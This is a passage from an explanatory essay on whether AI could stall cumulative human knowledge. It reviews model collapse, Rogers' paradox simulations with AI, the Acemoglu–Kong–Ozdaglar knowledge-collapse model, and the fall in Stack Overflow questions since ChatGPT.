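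In practice, developers can keep the old text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed later in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur when machine-written data are added to the original human data rather than replacing them. In a simple example that shows why, each generation estimates a single number, such as average sentence length, from the available text.

- If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, a new random error enters every time. The expected squared error after 100 generations is 100 times as large as after the first.
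- If each model learns from everything so far, including the human text, the second batch shifts the estimate by only half of its error, the third by a third, and so on. The expected squared error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds 1.64 times the first.

By late 2026, AI-written text had spread across the web, but the leading models had kept improving instead of collapsing. Wright and colleagues found that some newer models make more varied claims than older ones. Developers now deliberately train on machine-written text. They have a model write many solutions to a mathematics problem or a programming task, check them automatically, and keep the ones that work. This check, which Shumailov and colleagues' chains lacked, adds information that the model didn't have, much as listening to a violin did for its maker.

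Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect AI to stall cumulative culture. The risk is greater where there is little old human text and no automatic way to check new text, as in a language with few written records. Machine translations could make up most of the next model's training data in that language.

### Learning takes longer as knowledge grows

Even if knowledge were passed on perfectly, people would need time to learn it. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that this time grows as culture accumulates, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. British pupils learn arithmetic, algebra and calculus in the order in which people invented them, and even master's students in mathematics learn nothing discovered after about 1900.

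Researchers and inventors seem to be starting later. Mesoudi cites the economist Benjamin Jones's analysis of 294 Nobel prize winners and notable inventors. The age at which people were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. They didn't make up for this by staying productive for longer, and Jones traced the delay to longer training.

Mesoudi's model turns this into a ceiling. It has the same levels and costs that Czaplicka and colleagues later used: 1,000 units of effort for life, 5 to copy a level and 10 for each attempt to invent one. People copy first and invent with whatever effort is left. Progress stops when copying leaves less than the cost of one attempt, so

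highest level = (lifetime effort − cost of one attempt) / cost of copying one level

With these values, the ceiling is 990 / 5 = 198 levels. A larger population doesn't raise it, because it depends on how much one person can learn in a lifetime.

If an AI teacher halved the units needed to copy each level from 5 to 2.5, the ceiling would double to 396. At 1 unit per level, the amount Czaplicka and colleagues set for using their algorithm, it would be 990. The table, calculated from Mesoudi's figures, shows how many attempts at invention a person can still make after learning everything already known.

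| Levels already known | Copying costs 5 | Copying costs 2.5 | Copying costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 87 | 95 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 190 | 5 | 52 | 81 |
| 300 | out of reach | 25 | 70 |

When little is known, faster learning makes only a small difference, because people already have plenty of time for invention. Near the old ceiling, it gives each person ten times as many attempts at invention. If advanced fields are near such a ceiling, as the rising age of discovery suggests, AI teaching would help most there. This is the strongest reason in the formal models to expect better transmission to speed up culture.

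Speeding up invention raises the highest level culture can reach much less than speeding up learning does. If AI halved the time an attempt takes but left learning time unchanged, that level would rise from 198 to 199. People would reach it sooner, but they would still run out of time to learn.

We don't know how much AI can reduce the time it takes to learn. Suppose half of that time goes to finding and following explanations, and the other half to practice that nobody can do for the learner. Then even a perfect explainer could at most double the ceiling on how much a person can learn. Trials of whether people learn better with AI have had mixed results. Mesoudi suggests that the printing press and the internet also made knowledge easier to acquire, but the age at which people make discoveries kept rising through a century of improving communication.

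The ceiling also depends on what a model assumes about learning speed. According to *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, many other models assume that people learn faster when there is more left to learn, and in those models the resources needed for learning don't limit knowledge in this way. That assumption may sometimes be right, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in general.

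People also get around the limit by specialising, so that no one has to learn everything, and by skipping steps that later knowledge has made unnecessary, as schoolchildren skip the Babylonian system of counting in sixties. Mesoudi's model has a single line of knowledge and allows neither. AI could make both easier, by answering questions from outside a specialist's field and by doing the intermediate steps. If an AI learned the levels itself and invented the next ones, the limit would apply only to what people understand.

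## Copying versus finding things out

Faster learning gives people more time to make discoveries, but someone who can get a decent answer in a minute has less reason to spend a month looking for a better one. Mesoudi's model leaves out this loss of incentive, because the people in it spend all their spare effort on invention. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, modelled people who could either copy or find things out for themselves, and showed that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off.

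### Why copying stops paying

Suppose a village's fish gather in one part of the bay, and in any generation there is a 5% chance that they have moved. Some villagers are learners, who search the bay and always find the fish. Searching uses up 30% of the value of the catch, so their payoff is 0.7. The others are copiers, who go where a randomly chosen member of the previous generation went. Copying takes no effort, so their payoff is 1 if the place is right and 0 if it is wrong.

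The first copier does very well, because everyone in the previous generation found the fish, and 95% of the time the fish are still there. So more people copy. Soon many of them are copying other copiers, whose information may date from before the fish last moved.

Call the share of copiers p, the chance of a move u, and the chance that a copier is right a. The person copied was either a learner, who was right, or another copier, who was right with the same probability a. The fish must also have stayed put since then. So a = (1 − u)(1 − p + pa), which gives

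copier's payoff = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

This is Rogers' formula with free copying. The table applies it to the village.

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The village does best when about 60% of people copy. But at that point a learner can still go from 0.70 to 0.88 by switching to copying, so the number of copiers keeps rising. It stops at 88%, where copiers and learners do equally well. The village average is then 0.70, the same as before anyone copied. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox.

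The average ends up at 1 minus the fraction of the catch lost to searching. Making copying easier doesn't change that average, only how many people copy. If searching the bay used up 10% of the catch instead of 30%, the average would settle at 0.90. So in this model, a tool helps everyone permanently if it makes discovery easier, but only for a while if it makes existing answers easier to get.

Some biologists had argued that culture must make those who have it fitter, since natural selection produced the capacity for it. Rogers countered with an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", whose capacity for culture spreads by natural selection but leaves it no fitter than before. Among snerdwumps, the value of copied information "does not accumulate; it decays". Human culture has plainly let people live in places where their primate ancestors couldn't, so Rogers concluded that it must have something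 the snerdwump's lacks. He listed four candidates: people may copy successful individuals, prefer useful behaviours, choose between copying and learning according to how good the available information is, or improve what they copy.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a solution to the paradox in *Critical social learning*. A critical social learner copies first, tests the result, and learns individually only if the copy fails. In the village, this person fishes at the copied spot and searches the bay only if nothing bites. Critical learners rarely need to search and nearly always end up in the right place, so anyone who copies them gets good information.

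This strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, other strategies can't displace it unless copying is very unreliable, the world changes very quickly, or copying takes much more effort than finding things out.

In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues compared many more strategies by inviting people to enter them in a computer tournament. Simulated agents could use 100 behaviours, most with low payoffs, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by using a behaviour they knew, so they earned nothing in rounds they spent learning.

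The most successful strategies learned almost entirely by copying. Agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so anyone watching them saw mostly good behaviours, whereas trying something at random usually turned up a bad one. The winning strategy also gave less weight to older information. But strategies won by spreading through the population, and Rogers' model shows that a strategy can do that without making the population better off.

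### An AI that learns from everybody

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in a world where one behaviour is best at any time. The best behaviour changes with probability 0.01 per step. Individual learning succeeds with probability 0.66, which a penalty for learning reduces to 0.627. Agents with the right behaviour survive each step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. New agents replace those that die and usually inherit a survivor's learning strategy.

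Collins and colleagues measure how well a population understands its world by the share of agents who have the right behaviour and survive the step. If everyone learns individually, this share is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. When they let agents copy one another without penalty and ran the simulation for 200,000 steps, the share again settled at about 0.58.

They then added an AI that learns from the whole population. After each step, its chance of giving the right answer becomes the share of agents who know it. Agents lose nothing by consulting the AI, but the population still settled at 0.58. The result didn't change when they made the AI relatively more attractive by having agents lose more, or fail more often, when copying each other.

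By the paper's own formulas, someone who copies is right about 58% of the time and someone who learns is right 63% of the time, so even the first copier shouldn't gain. This weakens the simulation as evidence that people will give up learning for themselves and rely on an AI. It is better evidence that an AI can't improve a population by reflecting its average.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models people who either find a fact out at some cost or ask an AI almost for free, and whose writing then trains the next AI. This is the fishing village with the AI in place of the previous generation. Le proves that, if a correct answer is worth 1, the AI's error rate settles at the cost of finding out. If that cost is 0.3, the average payoff rises when the AI first arrives, because most people are still finding things out and the AI is accurate. The AI's accuracy then settles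 at 70%, and the average payoff returns to 0.70.

The problem gets worse when the AI trains on its own writing. With the village's numbers, 12% of people have to keep learning if people write all the training text, and about 18% have to if the AI writes 30% of it.

The strict paradox, in which nobody gains, requires everyone to have the same cost of finding things out. When Le varies this cost evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the AI writing 30% of the training text, the AI settles at 81% accuracy and the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. People who find things out easily keep doing so and gain nothing, while those for whom it is hardest gain most. This version is closer to real life and its result is much better, but the AI's accuracy still depends on how many people think it worthwhile to find things out themselves.

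Le also tested whether copied knowledge goes out of date in real language models, using facts about which of 50 cities each of 2,000 invented people lived in. Each model in a series trained on a mixture of 30% current text and 70% text from its predecessor. When nobody moved, models that started from their predecessor's settings knew where 65% of people lived, compared with 55% for models trained only on current text. When 40% of people moved between generations, the models that started from their predecessor's settings named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for those trained only on current text. The experiment used a tiny model and a single kind of fact, but it shows that copying can lead models to state outdated facts confidently, as well as leave gaps in their knowledge.

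### What raises the equilibrium

Collins and colleagues tried several remedies, first making the AI unavailable whenever its expected success was lower than that of individual learning. Agents relied on it much less, but the population stayed at 0.58. The rule protects each person from a bad choice but adds no new information for others to copy.

Letting people check the AI's answers worked much better. In this version, an agent consults the AI, notices whether the answer works, and learns individually if it doesn't. The chance of ending up with the right behaviour becomes

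1 − (1 − AI's chance) × (1 − 0.627)

If the AI is right 58% of the time, this gives 84%. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, which raises its own accuracy, and the cycle repeats. With the paper's survival rate, the formula settles at about 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.93. The advantage was smaller when the world changed faster.

This simulation assumes that checking is always accurate and has no cost. In Le's model, checking has a cost and is worthwhile only if that cost is less than c(1 − c), where c is the cost of finding things out. For the village, that limit is 0.21. If checking costs 0.05, the average payoff settles at 0.93. Some people don't check because they can rely on those who do. By Le's formulas, about two-thirds of people check if humans write all the training text.

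These are the most hopeful results for human use of AI, but Le hasn't tested them on real users, and they depend on the kind of question. Running a program to see whether it works takes far less work than writing it, but checking a new teaching method can take as much work as finding out for yourself what works.

The AI can also learn directly from the world, as systems that test their own answers already do. Collins and colleagues found that this helps a lot when the learning takes few resources and usually succeeds, whether or not people check the AI's answers. It helps because the AI keeps learning this way even when copying would be more worthwhile, whereas a person would switch to copying. If the learning takes few resources but often fails, the population does worse than before unless people check the answers. How often the AI updates matters less. Beyond a certain frequency, more updates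 make little difference, though a fast-changing world requires more of them.

### When using AI weakens learning

In the model so far, using the AI did not make people worse at learning for themselves. Collins and colleagues also ran a version in which each use of the AI multiplies a person's chance of learning successfully by 0.9, so seven uses cut it by about half. When people checked answers and could copy only from the AI, the population settled well below the level it reached without this penalty. Checking lost much of its value because it relies on people being able to find the answer themselves when the AI is wrong.

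When people could also learn from one another, which took more effort but didn't carry the penalty, they gradually switched from the AI to other people, and understanding stayed high. Phasing out the AI after a while also let a population recover from the low level of understanding.

The population can correct itself here because the penalty falls on the person who uses the AI, and agents with weaker skills survive less often. In the fishing village, the harm from copying falls on everyone else, so nobody has a reason to stop. Real people may correct themselves more slowly than these agents, since they may not notice their skills fading until they need them. The 0.9 figure is an assumption, not a measurement of how AI affects real learners, and the penalty never wears off in the model.

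### Choosing among several AI systems

Some of the same researchers later gave agents a choice of three AI systems. One learned from the agents who had copied in the previous step, another from those who had learned individually, and the third from everybody. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, report that when agents chose their sources at random, the population settled at 0.578, the old equilibrium. They then added a program that tracked how well every source was doing and told each agent how to learn and from whom. The population reached 0.926, although each agent could learn only from its ten nearest neighbours and one AI was always unavailable.

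This seems to contradict the finding that deciding in advance doesn't help. But that finding came from a setting with only one AI, which was never better than the population's average. With several sources, some are better than others, and agents differ in how well they learn, so deciding in advance can help. The program also knows how well each source performs. Somebody has to measure that, and keep measuring it as the world changes.

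Bhatt and colleagues also tested guidance with 80 people who answered mathematics questions and could hand a question to an AI or to another person for a fee. People working alone in an earlier trial got about 60% right. Those who chose freely when to hand over a question got 58%, and those who received suggestions got 61%. Scores were highest, at 65%, when the researchers also forced people who had made a mistake to hand over the next question on the same topic. With so few participants, these small differences could be chance, and they give no reason to think that people choose well without guidance.

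### Real payoffs and real behaviour

These simulations assume that there is one right behaviour at a time. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* models a more complex environment, where people have limited mental resources and can mix copying with individual learning. Copying then does raise the population's fitness, because people can specialise. For example, a villager who copies where to fish has time to work out how to build a better boat. Collins and colleagues also warn that a single score for a whole society's understanding hides who knows what, and that real AI systems learn from whatever data is available, which represents some groups much better than others.

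Survival is also an odd payoff to use, because a learner in the simulations whose discovery spreads to a thousand copiers gets nothing for it. Real discoverers can earn wages, patents and reputations, which return part of the benefit to them and give people a reason to keep finding things out. The more these rewards reach the person who did the work, the more they weaken the paradox. A chatbot that passes on an answer without naming its source may reduce them.

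People also don't always copy as much as the theory predicts. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would benefit them most. A review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, describes mixed evidence on whether people explore less when they can watch others, although several experiments found that they do. People may therefore be slower than the simulated agents to shift toward copying. But these experiments tested copying from other people, and an AI that answers any question at once could be more tempting to copy.

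### When knowledge builds up

Rogers himself pointed out the assumption that matters most for cumulative culture, which is that nobody improves what they copy. Ehn and Laland (2012) removed this assumption in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*. In their model, a solution can have any number of levels, each building on the one below, and more refined solutions are harder to copy in full. When the environment changes, all existing solutions become worthless.

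Pure copying still brings no lasting benefit. As copiers multiply, their payoff falls to that of individual learners, and if everybody copied, knowledge would disappear. An AI that only passes on what the average person knows should therefore bring no lasting benefit either, though neither Collins and colleagues nor Le simulated this. An AI that finds the best known answer and shares it, like the recommender of Czaplicka and colleagues, could do better.

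Checking helps less when knowledge builds up, because a critical learner has to decide what counts as good enough. In one of Ehn and Laland's examples, each further level of knowledge is worth less than the last. A population of critical learners satisfied with level 1 did worse than people who never copied. The best standard for the individual was level 3, but the best for the group was level 6, because others benefit when someone goes further than is worthwhile for that person alone. A programmer who runs an AI's code, sees that it works and moves on has checked it properly but, like the chimpanzees that kept to a method that worked, hasn't added anything.

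Trying first and copying only if that fails, as teachers often advise pupils to do with AI, also avoids the paradox. But everyone who does this starts from nothing, so one generation can't build on the last.

In Ehn and Laland's study, the strategy that accumulated the most culture was the "individual refiner" strategy, in which people copy first and then always try to improve the result. It depends heavily on people's own ability to learn. In one of their settings, a person working alone has an 85% chance of mastering each next level and climbs 5.7 levels on average. By their formula, cutting that chance by a tenth, the penalty Collins and colleagues set for using AI once, would lower the average to 3.3 levels. If AI weakens learning at all, the damage could therefore be greater where knowledge builds up than in the simulation by Collins and colleagues.

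Refining also has a free-rider problem. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, repeated the tournament with an extra move that let agents improve a behaviour they already knew. An agent gave up a round of earnings to make an improvement, and anybody who copied the behaviour got the improved version. As in the earlier tournament, strategies that did more of their learning by copying performed better among the 51 entries. Improved behaviours earned more, but agents generally didn't benefit from making the improvements themselves. While behaviours were still getting better, the most successful strategies improved them only under certain conditions. Once behaviours were highly refined, simple copying did well.

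In online programming contests where entrants can see and reuse each other's code, people copy heavily and still make progress. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that half of all entries were more than 0.9 similar to the current leader, on a scale where 1 means identical. Only 3.8% were at least half new lines. Entrants behaved much like individual refiners, and the rules gave them a reason to, because an exact copy of the leading entry can't beat it. An employee who needs something that works by a deadline has no such reason to improve on a chatbot's answer.

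## Shared knowledge as a by-product of effort

An employee who accepts a chatbot's answer and moves on may also stop producing knowledge that other people used to get for free. A programmer who spends an afternoon finding out why a program crashes does it to get the program working, but also learns how part of the system behaves and may post an explanation on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Thousands of strangers may later use that explanation, but it earns the programmer almost nothing.

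Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of what happens to such by-products when AI solves people's problems for them. In the model, shared knowledge can shrink to nothing, an outcome they call knowledge collapse, but only under particular conditions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe how social media posts soon turned this possibility into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge.

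### The disease and the patient

People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to decide well. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. Each makes the other more valuable. For example, a precise reading of the symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, which adds to shared medical knowledge. But each doctor's contribution to that knowledge is tiny, so doctors decide how hard to work based only on their own patients. The AI in the model gives each doctor information about the patient but adds nothing to shared knowledge.

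General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases appear and treatments change. The model puts this together in one formula:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + new knowledge) + drift

X is the stock of general knowledge. It is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate, so a larger X means a smaller error. New knowledge is what the current generation adds, and drift is how much the world changes before the next generation.

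Suppose the drift is 0.1 and every generation adds 1 to the stock. If the stock is 2.7, the addition raises it to 3.7 and the drift brings it back to 2.7, so every generation starts with the same stock. The table shows where the stock settles for smaller additions. The last column is the chance that a person gets the general part of a decision right, which in the model means landing within one unit of the truth.

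| Added by each generation | Stock settles at | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 42% |

Halving people's contributions here does only mild damage to shared knowledge, and even a 99% cut leaves some. Drift makes precise knowledge go out of date sooner than vague knowledge. A town's population figure that is accurate to within ten people is soon out of date, but one rounded to the nearest ten thousand can stay useful for years. As the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, it therefore takes less and less to maintain.

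### How the stock can collapse

The table assumes that people contribute the same amount however much is known, but in the model they contribute less as the stock of knowledge falls. For example, studying a patient is less worthwhile for a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. If effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain the stock, the stock keeps falling.

The next table illustrates this with the model's formulas and invented values. The drift is still 0.1, and AI halves what people contribute at every level of the stock.

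| Stock | Needed to maintain it | Contributed without AI | Contributed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 0.0034 | 0.0017 |

Without AI, people contribute more than enough to maintain the stock when it is 2 and slightly too little when it is 3, so it settles at about 2.8. With AI, they contribute too little in every row, and the stock keeps falling towards zero. When contributions didn't depend on the stock, the same halving only lowered the stock from 2.7 to 2.0.

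The bottom row shows that even without AI, a community whose stock of shared knowledge falls below about 0.26, perhaps after a war, can't recover by its own efforts.

Collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the model, the burden of effort e is e^α/α, where α sets the curvature and is unrelated to Henrich's learning error. When α is close to 1, an extra hour of work is hardly more burdensome than the previous one, so a small change in reward causes a large change in effort. The elasticity of effort is 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%.

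Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the stock of shared knowledge can get stuck at zero only if the elasticity is above 4, or equivalently if α − 1 is below 1/4. When the stock X is small, the contribution needed to maintain it is proportional to X². People's contributions are proportional to their chance of being right about the general part, raised to the power of the elasticity. That chance is proportional to the square root of X, so contributions are proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. As X approaches zero, they therefore shrink faster than X² when the elasticity is above 4.

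An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, because a 10% fall in the reward for effort then cuts effort by about a third. The table uses an elasticity of 6, at which an 11% fall in the reward halves effort.

Even when effort is this responsive, collapse is certain only if the AI is accurate enough to remove the high-knowledge state altogether, as it is in the table. Below that accuracy, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with little loses everything. With an elasticity below 4, better AI reduces the stock of knowledge, which approaches zero only as the AI's accuracy grows without limit.

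The threshold of 4 depends on the details of the model. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, general knowledge loses a fixed share each generation, however precise it is. By the same reasoning, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for a trap at zero. People might also be able to contribute without much effort, which would raise the threshold. If contributions fell only by half when effort fell by three-quarters, the elasticity would have to exceed 8.

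Collapse can also be very slow. If all contributions stopped, 1/X would rise by 0.1 per generation, so the stock X would take ten generations to fall from 2.7 to 0.73. In the example with AI, a stock of 1 loses less than 1% per generation. A generation may last a year in software and decades in medicine, so faster-changing fields would lose their knowledge sooner.

### Limiting the AI's accuracy

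More accurate AI helps people with their own cases but gradually reduces shared knowledge. Suppose a decision is worth something only if a person gets both the general part and the particular case right. With a 90% chance on the general part and a 60% chance on the particular case, people succeed 54% of the time. If AI lowers the first chance to 84% and raises the second to 85%, they succeed 71% of the time. If still more accurate AI moves the chances to 67% and 95%, success falls to 64%.

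Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people start with some idea about their own cases, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls that point the "sweet spot".

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could hold AI's accuracy at that level by adding random noise to its recommendations. If the stock of shared knowledge is already dangerously low, they suggest first withholding the recommendations until people have rebuilt it, then capping accuracy permanently. This moratorium works only if people can still rebuild the stock without AI, which in the example requires a stock of at least 0.26.

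The case for a moratorium depends partly on comparing policies by their long-run averages, which a temporary phase doesn't affect, however long it lasts. The comparison therefore leaves out the people who would make worse decisions during the moratorium.

A cap on AI accuracy would also be hard to set. When a community pools knowledge very widely, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the accuracy that causes collapse. Collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be at least 80% of the level that causes collapse. Nobody has measured either level, and a regulator would need precise measurements of both.

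Pooling knowledge better is a safer remedy, because in the model it always improves welfare. If everyone's contributions reached twice as many people, the pool would grow twice as fast for the same effort, which would cancel the halving in the example. But the accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, much as progress does in Henrich's formula. Pooling has no drawback in the model because everyone is estimating the same quantity, so the model leaves out the loss of variety that held back Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups.

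AI could improve how people pool knowledge, for example by making old discussions easier to find. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this and still find that the stock of shared knowledge vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves exponentially with accuracy, at a fast enough rate.

### What could stop the fall

AI itself may add to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI contribute a fixed amount in each generation of their model, which they call synthetic data, the stock of general knowledge can no longer reach zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it.

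How much it matters depends on how much AI contributes. By the formula, if people contributed nothing and AI added 0.1 per generation, the stock would settle at 0.95. If AI added 10, ten times what people add in the first table, the stock would settle at 6.2, more than twice what people sustain alone. Kallel and El Louadi consider the assumption that AI adds nothing to be the model's weakest, and give AlphaFold's protein structures as a counterexample. They also say AI can help people publish more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's difficult case into a report.

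Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs, but they expect much less elsewhere. The model is therefore more relevant to teaching or social work than to mathematics.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike: they learn for their own benefit, and nobody's main job is to pass knowledge on. Robbins cites research on why people live so long by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women in every population they examined were past childbearing age and still productive. Such people put much of their effort into helping younger relatives, so AI that makes learning less rewarding for novices wouldn't reduce that effort.

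In the model, these teachers would have the same effect as synthetic data. If they added 0.1 per generation regardless of what everyone else did, the stock would never fall below 0.95. This would prevent collapse but leave people right about the general part only 67% of the time, instead of 90%. But today's older experts learned their trade as novices, so if novices stop learning, there will be fewer experts to replace them as teachers.

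Curiosity and professional duty also keep people learning when the practical reward disappears. Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers won't abandon their training just because a machine answers well, since their licences, liability and reputation still depend on it. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that required training makes effort less elastic. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it probably differs a great deal between fields. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating it by comparing the public contributions of teams that get AI at different times. This would capture only the short-run response, while the model is about the long run.

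The collapse in the example depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless alone. But an AI that fixes a bug helps its user even if the user has no idea how the program works. If getting only the particular case right is worth a tenth as much as getting both parts right, people have some reason to make an effort even when the common stock is empty. With this one change to the example, the stock no longer collapses with AI but settles at about 1.5 from any starting point.

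Much more accurate AI could still push shared knowledge close to zero. But a modest change to this assumption is enough to reverse the result in the example, so collapse is hard to treat as a forecast. The slower erosion of shared knowledge depends much less on the details. It requires only that people contribute less when AI solves their problems, and that nothing else makes up the difference.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) describes a similar social dilemma with a different cause. In its model, using AI makes sense for each person, but widespread use can degrade the AI through model collapse. Developers have ways to prevent that, but the by-product problem remains even if the AI never gets worse.

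### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is the best-documented case. The economist R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona's team found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release.

The decline has gone much further since then. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives counts of new questions from the site's public database:

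| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The site had been shrinking for years, which many users blame on its harsh treatment of beginners, but that earlier trend explains only a small part of the loss. At the average rate of decline between 2014 and 2022, the site would still have received about 80,000 questions in September 2026. The true fall is probably steeper than the counts show, because they leave out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones.

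Other sites have done better than Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether people asked fewer questions in Reddit communities where ChatGPT could answer them, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. However, an earlier study had found a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. People may go to Reddit for other people's experiences and opinions as much as for answers. If so, Stack Overflow was unusually exposed, because most of its questions had a correct answer that a machine could supply.

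Evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Wikipedia also fits the model less well, because people write encyclopedia articles mostly for others, whereas a programmer who explains a bug had to fix it anyway. AI could still reduce contributions to Wikipedia, because articles are less rewarding to write when fewer people read them, and fewer readers means fewer potential editors.

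### Which contributions disappeared

The drop in the number of questions exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because another question about how to sort a list adds little to what people know. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a language model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from 33.5% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The mix of questions also shifted from topics that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily to rarer ones.

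Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists, but they measured shares of a shrinking total, and the site lost many of its hard questions too. They estimate that questions about 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below the earlier trend. If Python followed the same path, its advanced questions fell by about 28%, even though their share more than tripled. KIberblick's counts imply a larger overall fall of 96% between November 2022 and December 2025, in which case advanced questions fell by about 86%. Basic questions fell by at least 96% under either estimate.

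Easy questions can also be useful beyond the answers they get. Beginners used them to enter the field and its community, and Han and colleagues suspect that this entry point is disappearing. Whether beginners lose skills as a result is a separate question.

Reports differ on who has stopped contributing. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that newer users with few ties to the community left, while experienced contributors stayed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland that found the opposite trend among experts. Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Both findings could be true if the beginners left first and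 the experts then had fewer questions to answer.

Experts also leave for reasons other than AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examined a sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers. The share of accepted answers written by its most reputable users fell from 53.5% to 10.9% between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

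Some of the lost public reasoning may have moved elsewhere, since programmers now work through problems in private chats, company documents and conversations that AI developers may use for training. Kallel and El Louadi point out that counting posts on one site can't show whether knowledge has vanished or moved out of sight. In a reply quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's management similarly argues that the site's answers still reach people through AI tools. That is true of existing answers, but it doesn't replace the ones people are no longer writing.

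The loss should matter most for new software, which older answers don't cover. Whether models can learn enough about new tools from documentation and code alone is an open question, according to KIberblick. So far, AI has become much better at programming while Stack Overflow has emptied. AI can test its own fixes by running the code, so software may be the field where it can most easily replace the lost human contributions. Stack Overflow shows how quickly people can stop sharing, but it is probably a poor guide to how much harm this does in fields where answers are harder to check.

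### Keeping contributions flowing

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could cap AI accuracy. No company wants to make its own product worse, a country that leads in AI has little reason to agree to a limit, and accuracy is hard to define across many tasks. They think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be easier to introduce. They see more promise in improving how people collect and share knowledge that someone has checked.

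Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets reward predictions about individuals much more than replication and public reasoning. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and other communities to run shared collections of knowledge whose claims anyone can audit. Robbins proposes paying experienced practitioners in medicine, law, engineering and education to examine AI's answers over long periods and turn the errors they find into better standards and training data. Contributing to shared knowledge would then be paid work that doesn't depend on what people happen to learn while solving their own problems.

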